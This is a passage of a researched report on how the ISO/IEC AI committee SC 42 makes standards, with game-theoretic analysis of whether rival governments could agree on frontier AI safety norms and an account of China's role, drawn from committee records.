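# International standards bodies and shared AI safety norms across political systems

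## How international AI standards are made, and by whom

An international standard is a published document that describes an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a helmet or keeping a company's data secure. Two organisations in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), publish many of the best-known standards. Since 2017 they have had a joint committee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, where the national standards bodies of China, the United States, European states and other countries each have one vote.

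SC 42 matters to AI safety only if rival political systems end up with the same rules, and if those rules cover the severe risks of the most capable models, such as help with making a biological weapon, as well as how organisations manage themselves. Procedure affects both conditions because it determines who can put a subject on the agenda, who drafts the text and how many countries it takes to block it.

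### ISO, IEC and SC 42

ISO is a non-governmental organisation with 170 national standards bodies as members. IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology with close to 170 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also writes technical standards but, unlike ISO and IEC, is a UN agency. Each country takes part in ISO through a single national body. China's, SAC, is part of the state, while the American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit organisation.

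ISO and IEC handle information technology together in Joint Technical Committee 1, or JTC 1. It has 47 national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and over 3,600 published standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as participating members for its May 2026 plenary meeting in São Paulo, alongside the United States and a dozen European states. JTC 1's subcommittee for AI is SC 42.

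JTC 1 created SC 42 by a resolution at its plenary in Vladivostok and named Wael William Diab of the United States as chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017. ANSI became the secretariat, the national body that runs the committee's paperwork and meetings. The committee first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018.

The Beijing meeting had to settle the committee's purpose. ISO's board had excluded "societal concerns" from the committee's programme, although IEC's board had not. The delegates asked ISO to lift the exclusion, and its board agreed. If the exclusion had stood, the committee could have covered little beyond the engineering of AI systems. The founding was complete in May 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2024).

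The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating and 16 observing members, with 6 published standards and 22 in development, according to ISO. By September 2024 it had 32 published standards, 44 active projects and more than 800 experts, according to its business plan. The plan gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another, but 40 fits its total of 65 national bodies, 25 of them observers. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the standards reseller iTeh, listed 45 published standards in April 2026.

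Five working groups do most of the drafting: foundational standards (WG 1), data (WG 2), trustworthiness (WG 3), use cases and applications (WG 4), and computational approaches (WG 5). SC 42 also runs joint groups with other committees on topics such as software testing and functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps machinery from causing harm when something fails.

### Countries vote, experts draft

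The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set the rules for this process. ISO/IEC (2026) published the 21st edition in July 2026. According to a circular from ISO (2026), it took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced an older edition and three sets of supplements, including JTC 1's.

Each country has one delegation and one vote in a joint committee, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. Luxembourg's vote in JTC 1 therefore counts as much as China's. Each national body chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member) of each committee. P-members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. If a P-member misses a required ballot, ISO or IEC reminds it of its duties and makes it an O-member if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks. Every national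 body may vote on the late drafts of a full standard, even if it is not a member of the committee.

Companies have no vote, but national bodies can appoint their staff to working groups as experts. Under the Directives, some international organisations have category A liaison status, which lets them appoint experts and propose new standards but not vote. According to ISO, those with this status on SC 42 include the European Commission, the OECD, the engineers' association IEEE and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together.

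The experts sit in the working group "in a personal capacity", not as representatives of the country that appointed them. The group's chair (the convenor) and its editors must also set national positions aside. It is hard to know how closely people follow these rules in practice. Experts still have employers, and the Directives also recommend that they keep in close contact with the body that appointed them.

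Countries form their positions in mirror committees, national groups that follow the work of an international committee. China's is SAC/TC28/SC42, whose secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). India's is LITD 30, and the *Overview of LITD 30* from BIS, the Indian national body, gives an unusually close view of who takes part. Its list of SC 42 drafts from October 2024 names Indian experts from Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Intel, Samsung and the Indian Institutes of Technology. It also lists many volunteers with a note that they had contributed nothing further. Joining a working group takes a country much less effort than drafting steadily.

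### From proposal to publication

Under the 2026 Directives, a new International Standard passes through these stages.

| Stage | Text | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee | A committee decision; the item lapses after 24 months without a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members, in 12 weeks (or 8) | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at least five of those in favour promising experts |
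| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | P-members, after 8 to 16 weeks for comment | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies, in 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies, in 6 weeks | The same two tests |
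| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC offices | Correction of errors |

A small case shows the early steps in making a standard. At its Seoul plenary in April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered a preliminary item on removing personal identifiers from machine-learning training data. The committee supported an Indian expert as editor and asked its manager to call for others. Six months later, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) listed the item as an Indian proposal, ready for the new work item ballot.

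To pass that ballot, a proposal needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those in favor must commit to providing people to work on it (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members). Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against without a written reason.

Once a project starts, national bodies step back while experts develop the working draft and debate it until they reach consensus. National bodies return at the committee stage, submitting formal comments through their mirror committees. This stage also requires consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the other committee leaders judge whether opposition is sustained. Under the Directives, even sustained opposition is not a veto. The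 leaders must try to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail, and objectors can appeal. The chair may also skip the committee stage after the working group's leaders have consulted its experts.

The enquiry vote is the first in which enough votes against can stop a draft outright. To pass, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If forty P-members vote and nobody else does, eleven votes against stop the draft. If twenty countries from outside the committee also vote, all in favour, it takes fourteen P-members to stop it. Neither China nor the United States can therefore block an International Standard or push one through alone. A dozen European states voting together have a veto or come close to one, depending on turnout.

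A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise it usually returns as a final draft for a six-week vote, after which nobody may alter its technical content.

Time is the other constraint. ISO and IEC cancel any project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, took about that long under the older rules. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a justification study in spring 2020, and approved the project plan in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. If a committee started now on a text about the dangers of today's most capable models, the text would have to apply to models that do not exist yet.

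### Technical Specifications and documents from outside

SC 42 can also publish a Technical Specification, which committees use when a subject is still developing or when a draft International Standard has failed to win enough votes. Like a full standard, a Technical Specification can contain requirements, but the process is shorter. The committee stage is optional, there is no enquiry vote, and publication requires approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on votes against. In the example of forty voters above, a text with thirteen opponents would fail as an International Standard but pass as a Technical Specification.

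A Technical Specification carries less authority than an International Standard. ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. SC 42 uses them often, and BIS's October 2024 list includes specifications in progress on functional safety, societal and ethical concerns, and measuring uncertainty in AI systems. A Technical Report has even less authority. It passes by simple majority and may contain only information, not recommendations.

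A country's national body can propose an existing national standard as an international one. For years it could submit the finished standard to the committee by the "fast track", which skipped the earlier drafting stages and went straight to the enquiry vote. In October 2026 an "adoption process" replaced both the fast track and a similar JTC 1 route for specifications from industry consortia.

1. Any P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison organisation proposes an existing document, with the consent of whoever first published it.
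2. The proposer confirms that the document conflicts with no existing International Standard and that copyright and patents raise no obstacle.
3. P-members vote for four weeks on whether to begin, and two-thirds of those voting must agree.
4. All national bodies then vote on the text as an enquiry draft, under the usual two tests.

If the text passes but comments show that it needs immediate changes, the process ends, unless the proposer chose in advance to let the document move into ordinary development. The route thus favours texts that other countries can accept as they stand. (The name invites confusion, since people also speak of "adoption" when a country publishes an international standard as its own.)

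### Neighbouring committees

SC 42's sister subcommittee SC 27 also does work related to AI safety. It covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, so it has reason to address questions such as how to protect a model from theft or attack. SC 42 has repeatedly renewed a special group to work with SC 27.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. The Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN share work, allows an international committee and a European one to develop a text together. SC 42 sent a representative to JTC 21 in 2021, and a year later set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly.

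According to ISO, the committees' parent organisations, ISO, IEC and ITU, made four joint commitments in the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025. They promised to include socio-technical questions in standards work, deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, widen participation, and help build AI skills with public and private partners. None of these commitments concerns a particular severe hazard of AI.

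### Why voluntary documents carry weight

ISO standards are voluntary, but they gain force when laws, contracts or certification schemes refer to them. Governments may publish an international standard as a national one or cite it in regulation. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages this by giving international standards a special status, and it calls for governments to base technical rules on them where they fit. In the European Union, an organisation that follows a standard the Commission has cited for the purpose can be presumed to comply with the law. Buyers also write standards into contracts. Auditors certify organisations against some of them, including ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer who cannot inspect a supplier's AI may accept the certificate instead.

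The effect of each of these uses depends on what the standard requires. If it requires only a documented procedure, citing it in a law or contract secures only a documented procedure.

### Process norms and frontier-risk norms

For AI safety, much depends on how far a standard leaves the outcome to the organisation that follows it. A process norm sets out how an organisation must decide, assess and record, but leaves the result to the organisation. A frontier-risk norm names a severe risk of the most capable models and specifies at least one of three things: how to test for it, what level is too high, or what the developer must then do. The ladder below runs from process norms to frontier-risk norms, with an invented example sentence for each rung.

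| Rung | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Process only | "The organisation shall assess the risks of its AI system and keep a record of the assessment." |
| Hazard | "The assessment shall cover help that the system could give to a person who wants to make a biological weapon." |
| Test | "The developer shall compare how well untrained people complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks with the model and without it." |
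| Threshold | "The help is too great if people with the model complete twice as many tasks." |
| Response | "The developer shall not release a model above this threshold until an outside evaluator has confirmed that its safeguards work." |

ISO and IEC do not sort their standards this way. This report uses the ladder only to compare how specific texts are, and a more specific text is not always better, since a badly designed test can be worse than a careful process. But differences in specificity matter in practice. A developer could comply fully with the "process only" sentence, record that its model gives dangerous help to would-be attackers, judge the risk acceptable and release the model. The "hazard" sentence would require the developer to examine that danger but not to act on it, so a text that goes no further is not yet a frontier-risk norm.

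A document's type does not determine its rung. A Technical Report could describe biological risk in detail without requiring anything, while a Technical Specification could set a threshold that is binding on those who choose to follow it.

The Directives do not prevent SC 42 from writing stricter standards, such as limits on what a model can do. They ask committees to write requirements in terms of performance wherever possible, and a capability threshold is closer to that than a rule about record-keeping. But they also ask a committee to judge, before a project begins, whether one solution could serve the world's major markets. Where legitimate differences exist, the text may include options, provided these are few and have equal standing. Where no global solution is feasible, the project should not go ahead as an International Standard. Countries can agree to keep records even if they disagree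 about almost everything that goes into them, but to limit what a model may do they would have to agree on a specific number.

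## Why rival governments would agree on standards: the theory

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon made an early case for using standards bodies to spread AI safety rules between rival countries. He feared that governments competing to attract AI companies would relax their oversight. ISO and IEC already had ways to get experts to agree and to spread the results. He also expected small agreements to build trust for larger ones, citing as precedent the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework that led to the enforceable Montreal Protocol.

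Cihon did not expect this to work equally well for every standard. Drawing on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, he separated "network" standards from "enforced" ones. With a network standard, such as a Wi-Fi protocol, each user gains when others use it too. With an enforced standard, such as a limit on pollution, those who follow it bear the cost while the benefit goes largely to others. Two simple games show why the difference matters.

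### Agreeing on a format

Suppose two countries need a common format for describing AI systems. Each prefers the one its own companies already use, which is format A for Country 1 and format B for Country 2. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to Country 1 and the second is the payoff to Country 2.

| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
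| **Country 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both countries use A, switching alone would cut Country 1's payoff from 3 to 0 and Country 2's from 2 to 0, even though Country 2 would prefer that both use B. The same holds, with the countries reversed, if both use B. Either agreement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by switching alone, so it needs no inspectors.

The countries need a way to settle on one format. If they choose without talking, there is a third equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite three times out of five. They then match only 48% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, which is lower than if both used the format it likes less. A committee like SC 42 lets them agree on a format first, and rivals can use it without trusting each other.

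Governments that would all gain from a common standard may still fight over who gains most. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied such contests in ISO, IEC and the body that sets international accounting standards, using more than two hundred interviews and surveys of more than two thousand firms. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, their 2011 summary in The Regulatory Review, attributes influence to domestic organisation rather than economic power. The winners learned early what was on the agenda and presented a single position. European interests therefore tended to prevail in product standards, and American interests in financial ones.

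Büthe and Mattli also found that states played little part, which is less true now. In 2024 Brookings, a think tank in Washington, warned that governments seeking more influence over AI standards could damage a system that works from the bottom up. Rivalry can also change the payoffs in the format game. If each country subtracts from its own payoff some fraction of what its rival gains, Country 2 gets 2 minus that fraction of 3 under format A. This is still better than a mismatch as long as the fraction is below two-thirds. Above that, Country 2 would rather have no common format. Cihon saw this attitude in the contest over 5G mobile networks, where the US government blocked a foreign takeover of the chip company Qualcomm partly because it feared that China would gain influence over the standard.

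### Agreeing to hold back

A limit on dangerous AI capabilities is harder to agree on, because each country can either hold back or race, and one that holds back may fall behind one that races.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for Country 1 either way, and the same is true for Country 2. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

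Suppose both countries vote for an international standard under which developers should hold back. If nothing else happens, the numbers in the table stay the same and both countries still race.

A penalty can change the result. If a racing country loses an amount *f*, racing brings 4 − *f* against a rival that holds back and 2 − *f* against one that races, while holding back brings 3 and 1 respectively. Holding back is then the better choice in both cases once *f* is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a market or a contract. Cihon's example of such pressure on companies is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. He added that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

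The penalty applies only if someone detects the racing. If inspectors catch racing only half the time, the penalty must be greater than 2 to have the same effect. It must also apply to both countries. If only Country 1 faces it, Country 1 holds back, Country 2 races, and their payoffs are 1 and 4 respectively. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an assurance dilemma and quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Rivals therefore have a reason to work together on verification methods even if they agree on little else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found research on verification and protocols particularly well suited to such cooperation.

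Countries that meet repeatedly can also agree that each will hold back for as long as the other does, and race from then on if the other breaks the agreement. Breaking the agreement then gains a country 1 immediately and loses it 1 in every later round, so neither gains by racing if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A written standard helps because it can define what counts as racing. But the threat to race in response fails if the countries can't detect each other's racing, or if a short lead in AI decides the whole contest.

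### What the games predict

In theory, shared vocabulary and process norms should spread easily between political systems. Agreeing on vocabulary is close to the format game, and a process norm is easy to accept because the organisation keeps control of the outcome. Burdensome thresholds would not spread without checking and sanctions. Cihon reached a similar conclusion about research, arguing that the further a practice is from ordinary market transactions, the harder it is to get companies to adopt a standard for it. He thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community.

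A unanimous vote for a process norm is therefore weak evidence that rivals agree about safety. They might vote for it because it requires so little of them.

In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that American and Chinese technical experts readily worked together on technical standards in transnational bodies, while governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to the actors, the issues and the games they play, and calls the empirical analysis preliminary. The contrast fits the prediction, but the people, subject and venue all differ between the two cases, so it cannot show by itself which matters most. A capability threshold would be a hard case because it looks technical, but choosing the number means deciding how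 much danger is acceptable. In SC 42, experts would draft the threshold and countries would vote on it.

### The trade incentive

International standards have special status in world trade law largely because of Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Members that need a technical regulation (a mandatory rule about a product or how it is made) must use relevant international standards as a basis for it, including standards that are nearly complete. A regulation that follows the international standard for a legitimate purpose is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

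The duty does not apply when a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a government's legitimate purposes, which include national security and the protection of human health or safety. A government may also act quickly on urgent problems of safety or security if it notifies the other members. Governments would most likely cite these grounds for their own rules on powerful AI.

There are other gaps, several of which Cihon pointed out:

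- The agreement does not oblige a country to regulate at all, so a country that lets its developers race freely breaks no rule.
- It covers products and the processes related to them, which leaves out basic research.
- Scholars disagree about whether it covers digital goods with no physical form. If WTO law treats them as services, it does not.
- Formal disputes are rare. Cihon cites a WTO brochure from 2015 that counted some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and 6 disputes.

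Members do at least use the agreement's committee to discuss technical regulations on digital products such as AI, according to Azevedo's *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024).

In game-theoretic terms, the agreement gives countries an incentive to adopt the same rule but little incentive to adopt a strict one. It could even discourage strict rules. If the international standard is only a process norm, a government that wants a hard limit on capabilities must be ready to argue that the norm does not protect people enough. That argument may well succeed, but only the government with the stricter rule has to make it.

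Companies may be a stronger channel than the treaty. Cihon recalls that after the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same burden. An AI developer under a strict law at home could have the same motive, so national law could be a source of the penalty required in the racing game.

### Safety institutes as standard-setters

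If the full membership of SC 42 is unlikely to agree on thresholds, a smaller group might. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) looked to the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain and the United States had set up institutes, and others were following. The paper compared three groupings by responsiveness (how fast they could write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely people would accept the result) and technical expertise.

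| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier AI |
| United States and China, perhaps with the signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Global membership, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terminology and interfaces |

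The European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. The Seoul Statement, which ISO, IEC and ITU issued in 2025, is a different document. Fort did not treat the groupings as rivals. The signatories could write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later.

The scores are Fort's reasoned judgements, not measurements, and one is questionable. She rates SC 42 low on expertise because national bodies are generalists, but companies such as Intel and Infosys supply engineers to its working groups. The pattern in the last column is more persuasive. As the membership widens, the suitable standards become less demanding, which is consistent with the games. Only the group without China gets the thresholds. Sending those thresholds to SC 42 would bring back the original difficulty, since a country that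 voted for them could still decline to apply them.

Fort's plan needed institutes with more staff, wider mandates and strong political support. The institutes' position has since weakened. In December 2025 their international network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. Britain coordinates the network's ten members, which do not include China.

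The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026 (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so other countries could not adopt its tests.

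Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to models before release has been under threat.

The network has still produced something close to a standard. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on best practice, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. All of this concerns measurement, and AISI mentions no level of capability that would be too high. So even mostly like-minded countries have agreed on method first. Britain and Canada also agreed in October 2026 to collaborate on technical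 standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### What theory cannot settle

The pessimistic prediction about thresholds depends on giving a country that races alone a payoff of 4, a value nobody has measured. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. They count preventing mistakes, such as reckless military use of AI, among the gains from cooperation.

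Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 2.5 instead of 4, because winning a dangerous race is worth less than it seems. Each country then does best to hold back if its rival does, and should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is more than two in three. In that case, a published standard could matter even with no penalty for breaking it, provided it made each side more confident that the other would hold back. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes the major powers as beginning to agree about catastrophic risks. That agreement would tend to lower the payoff from racing alone, though each government might still prefer to have the technology first.

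The games also treat each country as one player, although companies build the models and may want something different from their governments. A lack of thresholds in SC 42's standards would not prove that the racing game is the right one, because, as Fort notes, some subjects need more basic research before anyone can standardise them. Even a committee of perfectly cooperative countries might have no thresholds yet. A proposal that rival countries voted down would point to conflicting interests, but if nobody has proposed a threshold, immature science could explain its absence just as well.

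## Who proposes, leads and votes: the committee's records

If SC 42 has set no limits on dangerous capabilities, either rival countries have blocked them or nobody has proposed any. Committee records help distinguish between these explanations because they list the countries that object to a project and the people who will edit it. The records also help in checking the common worry that China is taking over the committee.

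ISO and IEC do not normally publish how each country votes on drafts. But the resolutions of SC 42's plenary meetings name every country that objected or abstained, and the Indian standards body has put the resolutions from April and October 2024 online.

### Experts and posts

Much of what outsiders know about China's part in SC 42 comes from SESEC, the European standards organisations' expert in China, who follows the meetings of Chinese committees. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists 106 Chinese experts in SC 42, 23 of whom China's mirror committee recruited in 2024. In December 2025 SESEC reported more than 100, spread over all five working groups, six joint groups and two ad hoc groups. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the whole committee had more than 800 experts in September 2024, so about one in eight was Chinese, though this share is rough because the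 two counts are ten months apart.

China also has a large presence in the parent committee, JTC 1, with over 1,000 registered experts and 34 leadership posts, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). China has experts in every JTC 1 working group, but so do the United States, Germany, South Korea, India and Japan.

Registration is a weak measure of influence, as the idle volunteers on India's list showed, and holding a post is a stronger one. The convenor of a working group runs its meetings and has a large say in deciding when it has reached consensus, and a project editor writes the text that everyone else comments on. According to SESEC's December 2025 account, Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's five working groups, WG 2 on data and WG 5 on computational approaches, and China also provides WG 5's secretary.

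A November 2024 list from ISO/IEC JTC 1 confirms the claim about WG 5. It names Ning Sun of China as the group's convenor, and the only earlier convenor listed was also Chinese. But the same list names David Boyd of the United States as convenor of WG 2. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from the October meeting in Versailles, also thanks Boyd as a convenor.

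A later change could explain the difference. The Versailles plenary appointed convenors for WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4 for 2025 to 2027, but not for WG 2. WG 2 had changed convenor around April 2023, so a three-year term would have ended at about the time SESEC was writing. SESEC may also have made a mistake. Until a newer official list appears, the safe count is one Chinese convenor, with a second possible.

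| Post | Country of the holder | Date or term |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of SC 42 | United States | Until end of 2027 |
| Secretariat of SC 42 | United States | June 2026 |
| WG 1, foundational standards | Ireland | 2025–2027 |
| WG 2, data | United States (China, according to SESEC) | November 2024 (December 2025) |
| WG 3, trustworthiness | Ireland | 2025–2027 |
| WG 4, use cases and applications | Japan | 2025–2027 |
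| WG 5, computational approaches | China | November 2024 |
| Joint group on testing AI | United Kingdom | 2025–2027 |
| Joint group on health | Japan | November 2024 |
| Joint group on functional safety | Italy | November 2024 |
| Joint group on natural language processing | France, with South Africa | November 2024 |
| Joint group on conformity assessment | Switzerland | November 2024 |

Wael Diab, the American who has chaired SC 42 from the start, will stay until the end of 2027, according to ISO. JTC 1 will also have an American chair. JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), a Japanese edition of decisions by ISO's board, records the appointment of Laura Lindsay, whom ANSI nominated, for 2027 to 2029. Ireland, a country of five million people, convenes the two groups with the most influence over safety norms. WG 1 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and WG 3 handles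 trustworthiness.

Editorships follow a similar pattern. At its Versailles plenary, SC 42 renewed 27 editorships and co-editorships. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan held four each and South Korea three, while China, the United States, Canada and India had two each. Both Chinese editorships were for documents that SC 42 had already published. Germans were editing the standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, the rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and an amendment to the committee's basic vocabulary. In 2020 a German was also the editor of ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk. The list leaves out editors whose appointments did not need renewing, but among those it includes, Europeans were writing most of the texts on how organisations should manage AI.

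### What Chinese experts lead

SESEC's December 2025 account credits Chinese experts with six published SC 42 documents and five in development.

| Subject | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model description | Data quality process framework (ISO/IEC 5259-4) | Framework for describing machine-learning models (25623) |
| Computing | Overview of computational approaches (TR 24372); machine-learning computing devices (TR 17903) | Making model training more efficient (TS 42112) |
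| Performance | Assessing how well models classify things (TS 4213) | A wider successor, which also covers regression, clustering and recommendation (4213) |
| Knowledge engineering | Reference architecture (5392) | Adding structured knowledge to pretrained models (25872-1) |
| Control and risk | Controllability of automated AI systems (TS 8200) | Risks of generative AI (TS 25568) |

Nine of the eleven projects are about data, computing, performance or knowledge engineering (putting facts into a form that machines can reason with). Only the controllability specification and the draft on generative AI bear directly on safety. China's choice of projects makes more sense for a country whose companies sell chips, models and data services than for one that wants to use SC 42 mainly to shape safety norms.

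SESEC calls the six published documents international standards, but only two, on data quality and knowledge engineering, are International Standards in the strict sense. Two others are Technical Specifications, and two are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements. Six is about 13% of the 45 published standards that iTeh listed in April 2026, close to China's share of the experts.

A country generally "leads" a document when the project editor comes from that country. Xiaoqi Cao of China edited the controllability specification, for example, and Ruiqi Li edited the one on knowledge engineering. But countries can share the lead. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from the April 2024 meeting in Seoul, back Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors of the wider performance standard, so the United States could equally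 count that document as American-led.

Editors have influence because it is easier to keep a sentence that is already in a draft than to add a new one. The working group and then the member countries must still agree to the text.

### Why China's own count is so much higher

On 24 November 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced a far larger number, saying that China leads the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are foundational and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

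Most of the gap between 11 and 78 arises because SESEC counted documents in SC 42, while the regulator counted AI work throughout ISO and IEC. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies took part in the sectoral projects. The Chinese-language report *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) gives examples that include standards for smart cities, water management and the upkeep of industrial equipment, which other committees handle. Some of the 29 foundational standards may also come from outside SC 42. For example, the regulator's list of subjects includes human-computer interaction, and JTC 1 has a separate subcommittee for user interfaces. Eleven months of new projects would account for some of the rest of the gap.

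In the Chinese report, China "takes the lead" (牵头) on the 29 foundational standards but only "coordinates and promotes" (统筹推动) the 49 sectoral ones. In its English headline, however, Xinhua combines the two groups and says China leads all 78. Neither report lists the titles, so an outsider cannot match the standards with the ISO catalogue or tell how many are finished.

The Chinese government has reason to want a high count. Its industry ministry's 2024 guidelines say that by 2026 China should take part in at least 20 international AI standards and publish at least 50 national and sector ones. The international target requires only participation, so China, which has more than 100 experts in SC 42 and leads 11 documents there, could meet it with modest involvement in nine others. Such a target rewards the number of projects regardless of their content, which may explain why the list includes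 non-binding overviews.

### Chengdu and the wider committee

China has gained more ground in other parts of JTC 1 than in SC 42. According to SESEC's report on the Chinese mirror committee for JTC 1, China had 69 published standards in the five years to mid-2025, up from 32 in the previous five, and 57 new proposals, up from 36. In the subcommittee on the internet of things, China has led 17 of the 85 published and ongoing projects. China also provides the chair and the secretary of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which JTC 1 set up in 2022.

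JTC 1 held its plenary in Chengdu, in south-western China, from 10 to 14 November 2025. More than 100 delegates came, and 29 of them were Chinese. SESEC, drawing on a Chinese account, listed what the delegation had achieved:

- a new ad hoc group on neuromorphic computing (chips that imitate the way neurons work), with a Chinese convenor
- two technology trend reports under Chinese leadership, one on neuromorphic computing and one on unmanned systems
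- approval to revise a smart-city standard
- re-election of the Chinese convenors for smart cities and unmanned aircraft

According to that account, the delegation "successfully fulfilled all its participation tasks", which suggests that it arrived with a list of them. That breaks no rule at a plenary, where delegates represent their country. But experts in a working group are supposed to speak for themselves, so arriving with such a list there would be harder to reconcile with the Directives.

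ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025) confirms the new group but suggests its role was smaller. The group was to study the trend report and bring recommendations to the next plenary, so it could not write standards. At the same meeting, JTC 1 put Lindsay forward as its next chair, an American success missing from the Chinese account.

At the Chengdu meeting, Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of the brain-computer committee. The committee's Chinese chair answered, and an ad hoc group is to clarify what the committee covers. JTC 1 asked for a progress report by May 2026. Other countries evidently watch Chinese-led committees and can challenge them through JTC 1.

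### How countries voted at Versailles

At its Versailles plenary in October 2024, SC 42 passed 34 resolutions, 21 of them unanimously. In six, the committee asked its manager to start a ballot on a new project, and these drew most of the disagreement.

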